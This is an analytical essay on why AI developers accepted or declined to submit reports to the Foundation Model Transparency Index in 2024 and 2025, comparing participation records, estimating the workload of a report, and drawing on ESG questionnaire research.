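# Why AI developers accept or decline voluntary transparency assessments

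## What a voluntary transparency assessment asks of a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a recurring review of how much AI companies disclose about how they build, test and release their models. University researchers have run it since 2023. Since the second edition, they have asked companies to report this information themselves, and fewer companies now agree to do so. According to the Index's results page, 14 of the 19 companies approached in 2024 submitted reports (74%), compared with 7 of 23 in 2025 (30%) (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The two lists of companies differ, so the percentages do not track one fixed group.

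Some of the companies that declined gave reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one unnamed company said its team was too busy to prepare a report. How convincing that reason is depends partly on how much work a report takes.

### Foundation models and the case for asking

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that the company or its customers then adapt to many uses. The models behind chatbots are one example. People use foundation models to search for information, write, and generate images, video and audio, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A company that builds a foundation model is its developer.

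A user cannot tell from using a model which texts went into its training data, what the developer paid the people who wrote or labelled examples, or what the developer tested before release. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists groups that need this information: businesses deciding whether they can safely build on someone else's model, academics who use commercial models in research, policymakers, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that without information about training data, it is hard to work out which copyrighted works a developer used.

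In a voluntary transparency assessment, an outside body reviews what a company discloses, and the company has no legal duty to help. The assessors can score a company from public documents whether or not it agrees, and they did so for six companies in 2025. The 74% and 30% participation figures count only companies that submitted a report whose first version they wrote themselves. Two companies submitted no report in 2025 but gave a lesser form of help by commenting on the assessors' scores.

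### How the Index works

Researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton created the Index, and the lead author of the 2025 paper is at Berkeley. A five-member advisory board comments on the design. The team has some ties to the industry it scores. Wan and colleagues disclose that their Stanford hosts have partnerships with companies including Google and IBM, and say these did not affect the results. One of the lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, which the team says was after the scores were final.

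The assessment consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The researchers call them indicators, and each is worth one point. They fall into three groups, here with their numbers in the 2025 edition:

- **Upstream (34 indicators):** the resources that went into the model. The assessors want to know the five largest sources of each kind of training data, how the developer compensated data workers, the computing power, energy and water it used, what the model cost, and how the team that built it is organised, with headcounts.
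- **Model (30 indicators):** the model itself and its release. These cover its size and architecture, the tests of its abilities and risks, and the measures against theft of its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).
- **Downstream (36 indicators):** distribution and use. Examples are the number of queries per month, the five largest government contracts, the enforcement of usage rules and the protection of whistleblowers.

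No single team in a large company is likely to have all of this information. The engineers know the architecture, but it is probably lawyers and sales staff who know the terms of a data licence or a government contract.

Many developers offer several models, so to keep the task manageable the researchers ask about only one, the flagship. Each participating company chooses its flagship in consultation with the researchers. The guidance is to weigh the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. For 2025, Google's flagship was Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's was o3 and Meta's was Llama 4, according to the list of reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

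A company's transparency report sets out its disclosures indicator by indicator. In 2025, a participating company had four weeks to write its own, called a company-prepared report, and could ask for up to two more weeks. Wan and colleagues explain that this left time to collect information from internal teams and vet its release. For the first time, the researchers supplied a template with a sample answer for every indicator. When a company submitted nothing and the assessors wanted to score it anyway, they compiled an assessor-prepared report from its website, technical papers, regulatory filings and similar sources, using an AI agent to help with the search.

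Two members of the team then scored each indicator independently. In the 2025 edition, this meant 1,300 decisions across 13 companies. The scorers disagreed on 138 of them, which they settled by discussion. Their agreement rate was 89.4%, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. This suggests that the scoring rules are fairly clear, but it doesn't measure whether the companies' answers are true.

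During the response period that followed, every company, whether or not it had submitted a report, could contest its first scores or add information. Companies had one week for an initial reply, and many then had long email exchanges and video meetings. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The researchers first approached companies in late April 2025, and companies wrote their reports in May and June and responded to their scores in August and September. The 2024 round was shorter, at about three months, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024).

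### What earns a point

The indicators vary widely in difficulty. One of the easiest to satisfy covers the model's terms of use. Assessors award the point if the company refers them to the terms of service or the model's licence. If the model reaches users through several channels, the terms need only appear to cover most of them. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM's answer consists mainly of links to the terms of its own watsonx service, the open-source licence for its Granite models, and the terms of other sites that distribute them. All 13 companies earned this point in 2025. Developers already publish such terms for their customers, so they only have to find the right pages.

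Energy use in the final training run is much harder. To earn this point a developer must

- give a figure in a suitable unit, usually megawatt-hours, to at least one significant figure;
- describe how it measured or estimated the figure;
- make clear whether the figure covers a single training run or other work as well.

IBM gave an estimate for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier member of the family to which its flagship, Granite 3.3, belongs. It multiplied the hours that its graphics processors (GPUs) had run by the power each one draws, and then by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads in the data centre:

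832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kWh, or 757 MWh

Calculating energy use takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs are harder to get. Someone has to extract the GPU-hours from the training records and find the data centre's overhead factor. Someone with authority also has to agree to publish a number that competitors can use to judge the scale of the training run. Only IBM and Writer, which sells its models to businesses, disclosed their energy use in 2025.

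A developer that rents its computers may be unable to produce the figure. The assessors award the point anyway if the developer states what information it lacks and why, which still requires someone to work out what is missing and write it down.

As the energy indicator also shows, capacity has to cover the staff time, information and internal clearance that a company needs to complete an assessment by its deadline. Willingness is the company's readiness to be assessed if it has that capacity. A company that says it is "too busy" is claiming to lack capacity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacks capacity or willingness, since a company that cares little about an assessment will also assign few people to it.

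General answers often earn no points. When asked how it acquires training data, OpenAI repeated a passage from its published documentation, which mentions "diverse datasets" including public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a score of 0 for this answer. IBM earned the point by naming four methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data, and generating synthetic data with other models.

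The assessors award points for disclosing a practice, regardless of what the practice is, so a high score is good evidence that a company is open but weak evidence that it is careful. For example, a developer can earn the point on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would delay or block a release, by describing its thresholds or by stating that it does not use any. IBM earned the point on payments for licensed data even though it said that its contract with one supplier barred it from revealing the terms.

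### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources, searched by the assessors | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Company-prepared reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 company-prepared and 6 assessor-prepared reports | 40.69 |

The last average also appears as 40 in the abstract of the 2025 paper and as 41 on the results page.

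For the 2024 edition, the researchers kept the 100 original indicators but asked companies for information instead of searching the internet for it. Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for the change: internet searches could miss things, a company's own statement leaves less room for doubt, and open-ended searching took the researchers a lot of effort. The change moved much of that effort to the companies. It also let them reveal things they had never published, and on average each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from these disclosures, so it partly reflects the new procedure.

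The indicators also changed in 2025. Of the 100, only 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. Others became narrower, so a developer now has to name only its five largest data sources of a given kind instead of all of them.

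The averages for 2024 and 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable. Harder questions, a different set of companies, newer models and the return of assessor-prepared reports could all have contributed to the drop. Wan and colleagues control for the different set of companies by comparing only the nine scored in both years, and find that seven of them scored lower in 2025. That makes a real decline more likely, but it doesn't control for the change in indicators. Because 91 of the indicators were new or revised, a company that had reported in 2024 could reuse few of its old answers unaltered. It is unknown whether this discouraged any company from taking part.

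The December 2025 edition is the latest on the Index's results page, and Wan and colleagues described a 2026 edition as still to come. Citations of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) also refer to the 2025 edition. They are dated 2026 because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper that year.

### Model testing and legal reporting

The Index's assessors work from documents, whereas a tester needs access to the model, sometimes before its release, to give it questions or tasks and record what it does. The assessors check whether a developer has published test results and whether outsiders could repeat the tests. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies had published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

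Wan and colleagues argue that measurement in AI concentrates too much on the technology and too little on the companies that make it. They have a point, since testing will not uncover a developer's labour practices or its policy on whistleblowers. The drawback is that a disclosure review relies largely on the company's word. The procedure they describe has no step for checking a company's figures against its internal records.

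Unlike a voluntary assessment, reporting required by law can bring penalties for a company that refuses. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers that offer foundation models on the EU market must publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaching them a year later. Wan and colleagues read the Act as requiring little public disclosure from these developers, so it covers only a fraction of what the Index covers. The researchers aligned their 2025 training-data indicators with the EU's official template, so a company that has already prepared the required summary should find that part of the Index easier.

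A developer that declines to help with the Index faces no penalty. The researchers may score it from public sources or leave it out of the results. Ten of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025 neither submitted a report nor received a score.

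## How companies are approached and what they answer

The researchers who run the Index have approached companies differently in each edition and have also changed how they treat a company that sends them nothing.

### The request in each edition

In 2023, the researchers used only public sources and did not ask companies for reports. Bommasani and colleagues report that the ten companies received their scores and had two weeks to contest them before the final scores came out that October. A company appeared in the results whether or not it responded, so there is no participation rate for that year.

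For the second edition, the researchers wrote to the leadership of 19 companies in December 2023 and January 2024 and asked each for a report covering all 100 indicators. Those that agreed wrote their reports in February. The indicators were unchanged from 2023 and had been public since October 2023, along with the standard for earning each point, so a company could see what it would have to answer before it replied. The researchers published a report only after the company had validated it and approved its release.

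Companies got less notice for the 2025 edition. The researchers designed new indicators from January to March, outside reviewers commented on them in March and April, and the invitations went out in late April, shortly before writing began. Companies therefore had a few weeks at most to decide whether they could answer a mostly new questionnaire. They had at least as much time to write as in the earlier edition, but probably less time to find people to do it.

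| Step | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a report | None | December 2023 – January 2024, to 19 companies | Late April 2025, to 23 companies |
| Companies write reports | – | February 2024 | May – June 2025 |
| First scoring | Before the two-week rebuttal | March 2024 | July – August 2025 |
| Companies respond to scores | Two weeks | April 2024 | August – September 2025 |
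| Publication | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |

The list of companies also changed for 2025. Wan and colleagues looked for developers of prominent models across a range of countries, business types and kinds of model. They left out universities, non-profits and companies that had released no foundation model that year. At least five of the 23 were Chinese: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and 01.AI. Four people outside the team helped engage Chinese companies, but none of the five submitted a report.

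Companies that decline may also now be scored anyway. In 2024 the researchers left out the five companies that sent no report. In 2025, 16 companies sent none, and the researchers scored six of them, chosen for their importance. They picked xAI and Anthropic because both work at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney as a maker of image models, and Mistral, which is French, to represent Europe. xAI submitted nothing in either year, so it has a score for 2025 but not for 2024. Wan and colleagues do not reproduce their invitation, so it is unclear whether companies knew when they replied that they might be scored even if they declined.

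### Who handles the request

The acknowledgments in both papers list company staff who dealt with the researchers. The 2024 list has 57 people at 14 developers, and the 2025 list has 39 people at ten companies. Neither gives job titles, but many of the people hold well-known positions.

In 2024, the request reached the chief executives of several start-ups. The researchers thank those of Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Mistral and Writer. The contacts listed for other companies include senior researchers and policy staff, among them Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Joelle Pineau, who then led Meta's AI research; and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work. These people could commit a company to taking part, or at least get a decision. The lists don't show who filled in the answers, and they may leave out lawyers and others who had to approve them.

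Larger companies did not always have more contacts. Google had ten in 2024 and seven in 2025, but Amazon had two and then three, fewer than Writer, a far smaller company, which had four and then five.

A company that keeps the same contact from one edition to the next might find it easier to agree to take part again, since that person knows what the work involves. Six of the seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 had at least one contact in common with 2024. Meta was the exception, with six contacts in 2024 and three different ones in 2025. However, Anthropic and Mistral also kept contacts from 2024 and did not submit reports.

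Stability AI, which makes image and video models, by contrast submitted a report in 2024 but did not reply in 2025. The researchers may no longer have had a usable contact there. One of the company's three contacts in 2024 was Ben Brooks, whom the 2025 paper thanks separately as a reviewer of the new indicators, which suggests he had left the company by then. However, Meta replaced all its contacts and still took part.

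### Five kinds of answer

A company can answer at two points: when the invitation arrives, and again when the assessors send it a first set of scores. Between them, these allow five kinds of answer:

- a full report, the only answer that counts as participation;
- help only in the response period, where it submits no report but corrects or adds to the one that the assessors compiled;
- an undecided reply, where it is interested but doubts that it has the capacity to finish by the deadline;
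- a stated refusal, with or without a reason;
- silence.

Only companies that the assessors decide to score can help during the response period, so Apple and Nvidia, which were not scored in 2025, could not have helped that year.

Assessors decide whether to score a company that submits no report, so the score does not show how the company answered their invitation. For the 2025 results, Wan and colleagues say which of the unscored companies declined and which did not reply, but they say only that the six companies scored from public sources did not submit reports. Four of these, Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, may have refused, ignored the message or discussed it at length. The other two, Anthropic and DeepSeek, later responded to their scores, but the paper does not give their original answers to the invitation.

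The table lists every company the researchers name for either year and groups those with the same history. BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow count as one developer because they built the StarCoder model together.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer | Full report | Full report |
| Anthropic | Full report | No report; responded to its scores |
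| Mistral | Full report | No report; scored; answer to invitation not stated |
| Microsoft | Full report | Declined |
| Stability AI | Full report | No reply |
| Adept, Aleph Alpha, BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow | Full report | Not on the named list |
| Cohere | Declined | Declined |
| Inflection | Declined | Not on the named list |
| 01.AI | No report; answer not stated | Declined |
| xAI | No report; answer not stated | No report; scored; answer to invitation not stated |
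| Databricks | No report; answer not stated | Not on the named list |
| DeepSeek | Not approached | No report; responded to its scores |
| Alibaba, Midjourney | Not approached | No report; scored; answer to invitation not stated |
| Zhipu AI | Not approached | No reply |
| Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Nvidia | Not approached | Declined |

One company is missing from the 2025 column. Wan and colleagues write that ten of the developers they contacted did not participate, but they name only nine: two that did not reply and seven that declined. Subtracting seven reports and six scored companies from 23 leaves ten, so the paper probably has the right count but omits a name.

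Wan and colleagues say that "the majority of companies" submitted reports. This is true of the 13 companies they scored (54%) but not of the 23 they contacted.

The record for 2024 is even less detailed. Bommasani and colleagues mention in a footnote that Cohere and Inflection, which had both appeared in the 2023 results, declined. The paper lists 01.AI, Databricks and xAI among the companies contacted but does not give their answers.

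### What changed between 2024 and 2025

All seven companies that submitted a report in 2025 had also submitted one in 2024. The other seven participants from 2024 dropped out. Microsoft declined, and Stability AI did not reply. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports, but the assessors scored them anyway.

The remaining three are Adept, Aleph Alpha and the Hugging Face group, and the researchers may never have asked them again. Wan and colleagues don't name any of the three among the companies they contacted, although one could be the unnamed tenth. They excluded companies with no new model in 2025, which may have included some of the three, and they mention that Aleph Alpha had dramatically changed its business model. So two or three of the seven lost reports probably don't reflect a company's decision to decline the 2025 request.

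Of the 22 companies named for 2025, half had submitted a report the year before:

| History | Approached in 2025 | Submitted a report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a report in 2024 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Approached in 2024, submitted nothing | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Not approached in 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The missing company submitted no report either. If it had taken part in 2024, the first rate would be 7 of 12, or 58%. If it had not, one of the zero rates would be based on one more company.

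Chance is a poor explanation for this split. Suppose that seven acceptances had fallen at random among the 22 companies. The probability that all seven would land on the 11 earlier participants is the number of ways to choose seven companies from those 11, divided by the number of ways to choose seven from all 22:

330 ÷ 170,544 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%

The link has at least two possible explanations. Writing one report may make the next one easier, since the company already knows who holds which information and who has to approve it. Or the companies that took part in the 2024 round may have been more willing to be assessed from the start, and so agreed again. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

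Having been in the Index before mattered much less in 2024, when no company had yet written a report. Eight of the ten companies that the researchers had scored in 2023 agreed, as did six of the nine that were new to the Index. A year later, the researchers approached eight new companies and none agreed.

The participation rate fell from 74% to 30% for two reasons. Of the 11 earlier participants that the researchers are known to have asked again, a little over a third did not take part, and no new companies joined. The lack of new companies lowered the rate more, since it would have been 64% if the researchers had written only to those 11.

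The newcomers of 2025 were a different kind of company from those of 2024, so new companies in general have not necessarily become harder to recruit. Four of the eight newcomers in 2025 are Chinese, and three others, Adobe, Apple and Nvidia, are best known for products other than foundation models. The 2024 newcomers included IBM and Microsoft, but also small developers such as Adept, Aleph Alpha and Writer, whose business was building models. A similar group might have been more willing to take part in 2025.

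### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. It submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so it dropped out by the definition of participation. Stanford CRFM cites this and Mistral's similar move as evidence that companies engaged less with the Index.

In a footnote, however, Wan and colleagues say that Anthropic's staff "extensively engaged" with them, and that it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into the Index than it had the year before. For 27 of the 100 indicators, the finished report includes a statement from Anthropic that the company does not disclose the information. The assessors compiled the first version from public sources, so Anthropic presumably supplied these statements afterwards, which would have required its staff to go through a good part of the questionnaire.

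Anthropic therefore differs from the participants in who wrote the first draft and when. A company that waits for the assessors' draft avoids the initial search through its own documents, can concentrate on the indicators it wants to contest, and does its share of the work in August and September instead of May and June. A company might prefer this because it has too few people free in the spring, or equally because it does not want to volunteer anything until it has seen its score. Wan and colleagues do not give Anthropic's reason.

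Anthropic gave the second kind of answer. It helped only during the response period, but it helped a lot, so counting it as a refusal would be misleading.

Wan and colleagues list DeepSeek, like Anthropic, as a company that submitted no report but engaged after receiving its scores, though they give much less evidence of DeepSeek's engagement. They do not describe what it sent or thank any of its staff by name, so the engagement could have been anything from a single objection to a month of correspondence. Still, DeepSeek had never dealt with the Index before, and it is the only one of the five Chinese companies that the researchers report helped at all.

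The 2025 acknowledgements list six people at Mistral, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and two at xAI, but Wan and colleagues do not say that either company engaged with its scores. These people may have discussed the invitation, or they may have dealt with the finished report, which the researchers sent to all 13 companies for validation before publication. Either way, several senior people at Mistral had some contact with the researchers, and the company still sent no report of its own.

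### Companies that are interested but unsure

The table lists no company as undecided. Neither Bommasani and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues describe a company that wanted to take part but doubted it had the capacity. The nearest case is the unnamed company that said its team was too busy, which the researchers list among the reasons for declining.

Some companies may well be undecided at first, since a request that needs several departments to cooperate within weeks is likely to produce some hesitation. They would be hard to spot in the published results, because each is eventually recorded under another outcome. An undecided company may find the staff to prepare a report and submit it, perhaps with the two-week extension, though Wan and colleagues do not say how many companies asked for extra time. It may also run out of time and decline, or never send a final answer. If it is important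 enough, the assessors may score it anyway, and the results then don't show its original reply. There could be a case like this behind the contacts at Mistral, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

The number of companies that agreed to prepare reports matches the number that submitted them suspiciously well, at 14 each in 2024 and seven each in 2025. Neither paper mentions a company that agreed and then failed to submit. Companies may have checked that they had the capacity before agreeing. The researchers may also count a company as having agreed only if its report arrived, in which case the figures would not distinguish a company that tried and gave up from one that refused.

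The published record of the Index does not distinguish companies that were undecided from those that refused. The researchers could easily fix this in a future edition by publishing the date and type of each company's first and last replies.

### Response rates elsewhere

Some reviews of AI companies have no response rate to compare, because a company can do well or badly in them without deciding whether to cooperate. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, published a review of how 13 foundation model providers document the effects of their models after release. The review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The 2023 Index used a similar method.

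A better comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, expert reviewers grade companies' safety practices using public material and a voluntary survey. Three of seven companies returned the survey for the July 2025 edition: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

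Five of eight companies returned the survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). In the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) writes that five companies took part "for the first time". This probably means that no earlier edition had as many as five participants, because the announcement lists OpenAI as a participant and OpenAI had already returned the July survey. The announcement also lists Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic returned the survey this time.

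The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the index covers nine companies and that its seven reviewers again used survey responses from those that took part. The last confirmed count of returned surveys is from December 2025.

The response rate for this survey rose during 2025, while the Index's fell to less than half its 2024 level. Each edition of the survey covered only seven or eight companies, so two more replies are enough to produce the rise, and it is weak evidence of a trend. But it does suggest that AI companies did not stop answering outside assessors altogether in 2025.

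The two assessments also approached some of the same companies at about the same time. The institute published its survey results in July 2025, just after companies had written their reports for the Index. All seven companies in the July survey had also received an invitation from the Index:

| Company | Safety survey, July 2025 | The Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Returned | Full report |
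| Google (Google DeepMind in the survey) | Not returned | Full report |
| Meta | Not returned | Full report |
| xAI | Returned | No report |
| Zhipu AI | Returned | No reply |
| Anthropic | Not returned | No report; responded to its scores |
| DeepSeek | Not returned | No report; responded to its scores |

Only OpenAI both wrote a report for the Index and returned the safety survey. Four other companies did one but not the other. Google and Meta wrote reports, while xAI and Zhipu AI returned the survey. Zhipu AI never replied to the Index researchers.

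These four were evidently able to answer one outside questionnaire that spring or early summer, but they may not have been able to answer both. The requests cover different subjects and may have reached different departments, especially at Google, where the survey concerned its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A small team might also have had time for only one. Even so, a company's failure to answer one assessor is a poor predictor of how it will respond to another.

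## What "we lack the capacity" can mean

Only one company is on record as declining the Index for lack of capacity. Wan and colleagues don't name it, and they say in half a sentence that its team was too busy. They don't quote its message or say whether it asked for more time. It is probably one of the seven companies they list as having declined, but nothing else in the paper helps identify it.

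"Too busy" could describe at least four situations:

- the people who would write the report have no free hours;
- too many people have to agree before the company can release anything;
- someone outside the company holds the information;
- the deadline clashes with a product launch or another fixed date.

A longer deadline would solve some of these problems but not others.

If the company is short of staff hours, a longer deadline helps because the same few people can spread the work over more weeks. It doesn't help a team that is always overloaded, since that team may have no spare hours in the extra weeks either. Documentation teams are prone to constant overload. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI documentation, says that thorough documentation takes a lot of resources and that organisations in a hurry to release products often treat it as secondary. Unclear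 questions also take up hours. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues found many cases where a developer seemed to have misunderstood an indicator and so left out the information it needed to earn the point.

Getting everyone to agree is a different problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that a large developer may have to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before it releases information. Each may need only a few minutes per answer, but they often have to work one after another, because a lawyer can't review an answer before an engineer has written it. More time helps if the answers are waiting in a queue, but not if someone in the chain objects to publication. In that case, the company's real reason is the objection rather than a lack of capacity.

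Other companies hold some of the information. A developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures, and a developer that sells its model to other businesses may not know what their users do with it. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in 2025, both said they lack such data from the businesses that deploy their models. More time helps only if the other company is willing to share, and a cloud provider has no reason to meet the Index's deadline.

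A scheduling conflict is the easiest problem to solve, because moving the deadline by a month or two may be enough. Developers with models on the EU market faced one in the 2025 round. They wrote their reports in May and June, shortly before their duties under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August, and the code of practice that spells out those duties came out midway through the round. Many of the same lawyers and policy staff would probably have worked on both the reports and compliance with the Act. The researchers' two-week extension would still have ended before 2 August.

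### How many hours a report might take

Neither of the Index's two most recent papers gives the hours that companies spent on their reports, so any figure is a guess. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 100 indicators takes three hours to research and write up, and that 30 of them also need four hours of legal review:

100 × 3 + 30 × 4 = 420 hours

At 40 hours a week, one person works 160 hours in four weeks and 240 in six. The report would take about 2.6 people working full-time for the standard four weeks, or 1.75 people for six weeks with the full extension.

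Over four weeks, 420 hours is about 5% of total staff time at a start-up of 50 people and about 0.003% at a company of 100,000. This comparison understates the burden on the large company, because only a few of its employees know the answers, and they may be just as busy as their counterparts at the start-up.

The total depends heavily on the assumed three hours per indicator. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as emissions, working conditions and board oversight, offer a rough check because many rely on long questionnaires. In IR Impact's *Know the score*, the head of investor relations at Garanti Bank in Turkey estimates that the bank spends around 2,000 hours a year on about 20 questionnaires, or about 100 hours each, including the time to get data from other departments. According to the article, the questionnaire for the Dow Jones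 Sustainability Indices has 80 to 120 questions, so an hour per question seems realistic for a company with practice.

Another survey implies an even lower figure. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *ESG disclosure onslaught puts sustainability chiefs in a bind*, chief sustainability officers receive about 50 questionnaires a year, each with around 50 questions, and spend about half their working time on them. If they work 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 1,000 hours for 2,500 questions, or 24 minutes per question. This excludes the time of colleagues who supply the data.

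| Hours per indicator | Total, with 120 hours of legal review | People needed for four weeks | People needed for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 160 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 220 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 420 | 2.6 | 1.75 |

The true figure for 2025 is probably above the lowest row, because ESG staff answer similar questions every year, whereas 91 of the Index's indicators were new or revised. The totals also leave out the response period, when companies updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. At three hours each, those updates would add about 57 hours.

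Even the highest total, 420 hours, would cost a modest $42,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. IBM told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million, so the report would cost roughly 0.5% as much as the model it describes. Companies often spend far more on ESG ratings. Cyprus Mail (2023) reports a survey by the consultancy ERM in which listed companies put their ratings-related costs at $220,000 to $480,000 a year on average. A company that can afford to train a flagship model can therefore afford the report, though it may still struggle to free the right two or three people in the right month.

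### Testing the capacity explanation

The claim that a company declined because it lacked capacity combines four separate claims:

1. A report takes a lot of work from particular people within a few weeks.
2. The company did not have that time to spare.
3. It could not have freed the time by the deadline.
4. If it had had the time, it would have submitted a report.

The first claim is well supported, whichever row of the table is most accurate. Answering one hundred questions on subjects from chip counts to whistleblowers will take any company a lot of work.

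The second is hard to check from outside, but it implies that small companies should decline more often, because they have fewer people to spare. Several small companies took part anyway. Bommasani and colleagues class nine of the 14 developers that submitted reports in 2024 as start-ups, and four of those, Adept, Aleph Alpha, Mistral and Writer, were new to the Index. AI21 Labs and Writer submitted reports again in 2025 and scored 66 and 72, behind only IBM. Around half of their points in 2024 came from information they had never published before, so they had done more than copy out existing documents. AI21 Labs also released the first model card (a short public description of a model) for its flagship during the 2024 process.

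Taking all the named companies together, the large ones did submit reports more often:

| Edition | Large technology companies | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| 2025 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The large companies are Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft in both years, plus Adobe, Alibaba, Apple, Baidu and Nvidia in 2025. This grouping is rough, since the other developers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't small. The difference is in the direction the capacity explanation predicts, but it could easily be chance. If the seven reports in 2025 had come from a random seven of the 22 named companies, large companies would have written at least four of them 38% of the time. If the 14 companies that submitted reports in 2024 had been random, all five large companies would have been among them 17% of the time. Size may matter a little,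 but it clearly doesn't determine whether a company submits a report.

The third claim is weakest when a rich company makes it. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia all declined in 2025. Wan and colleagues do not match reasons to names, so it may be that none of the three said it was too busy. If one did, it could certainly have paid for a few hundred hours of work, and Microsoft had written a report the year before. A rich company that says it lacks capacity usually means that it gave other work priority, which can be a perfectly good reason. Wan and colleagues similarly attribute much of the variation in scores to companies' choices, because some companies disclose nearly everything and others almost nothing under the same market conditions.

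Large companies could fairly reply that they can pay for more staff hours but can't quickly get their departments to agree. A consultant has no authority to release an energy figure, and a new employee doesn't know whom to ask. A large company also tends to have more departments with an interest in each answer, and to face more lawsuits and regulators. If four reviewers each take a week to reply, one answer uses up the standard writing period even if none of them spends more than ten minutes on it. At a start-up, the chief executive may be able to approve the whole report alone. Writer's chief executive was among the researchers' contacts in both years.

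The reply shows that a rich company can sincerely say it lacked capacity. But Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta also have lawyers and executives to consult, and all four cleared their reports in time in 2025. A company's leaders can also tell reviewers to prioritize an item, as they presumably do before a product launch. Slow clearance is therefore a plausible reason for a company to miss one deadline, especially if it has never written a report before, but a less convincing reason for it to decline year after year.

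The fourth claim is about what a company would have done in other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers could test it by offering the company more time or less work, but Wan and colleagues do not say whether they did so with the company that was too busy.

A company can also reduce the work by answering only part of the questionnaire. In their 2025 reports, Amazon stated that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google said the same for 30. Writing such a statement takes minutes. A company with little time could do this for half the indicators and still submit a report, though it would get a low score. If it would rather submit nothing than an incomplete report, its concern is at least partly about how it would look.

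### What ESG questionnaires show

ESG questionnaires are older than the Index, and researchers have studied why companies don't answer them. Much of this research concerns CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a British non-profit that started in 2000 and sends companies an annual questionnaire about climate change. CDP uses the influence of more than 800 institutional investors to encourage companies to reply, according to the University of Toronto's *EGL Working Paper 3* (2018).

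Ott, Schiemann and Günther (2017), in *Disentangling the determinants of the response and the publication decisions*, studied whether companies answered CDP and whether they let it publish the answer. The data covered 11,187 firm-years (one company in one year) from 60 countries between 2006 and 2010. They used a sequential logit model, which first estimates the probability that a company responds and then the probability that a responding company publishes. They found that the decision to respond depends partly on a company's available financial resources and on whether it has a certified environmental management system, a formal procedure for tracking and managing its environmental effects. The decision to publish depends on different factors.

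This is some of the best evidence that capacity matters, since a company with money and ready-made data can answer more easily. But companies that set up an environmental management system may also care more about the subject, so the finding doesn't fully separate capacity from willingness. Every report in the Index is public, so a company it approaches has to decide whether to answer and whether to publish at the same time. The company may have plenty of capacity to answer but decline because it doesn't want to publish.

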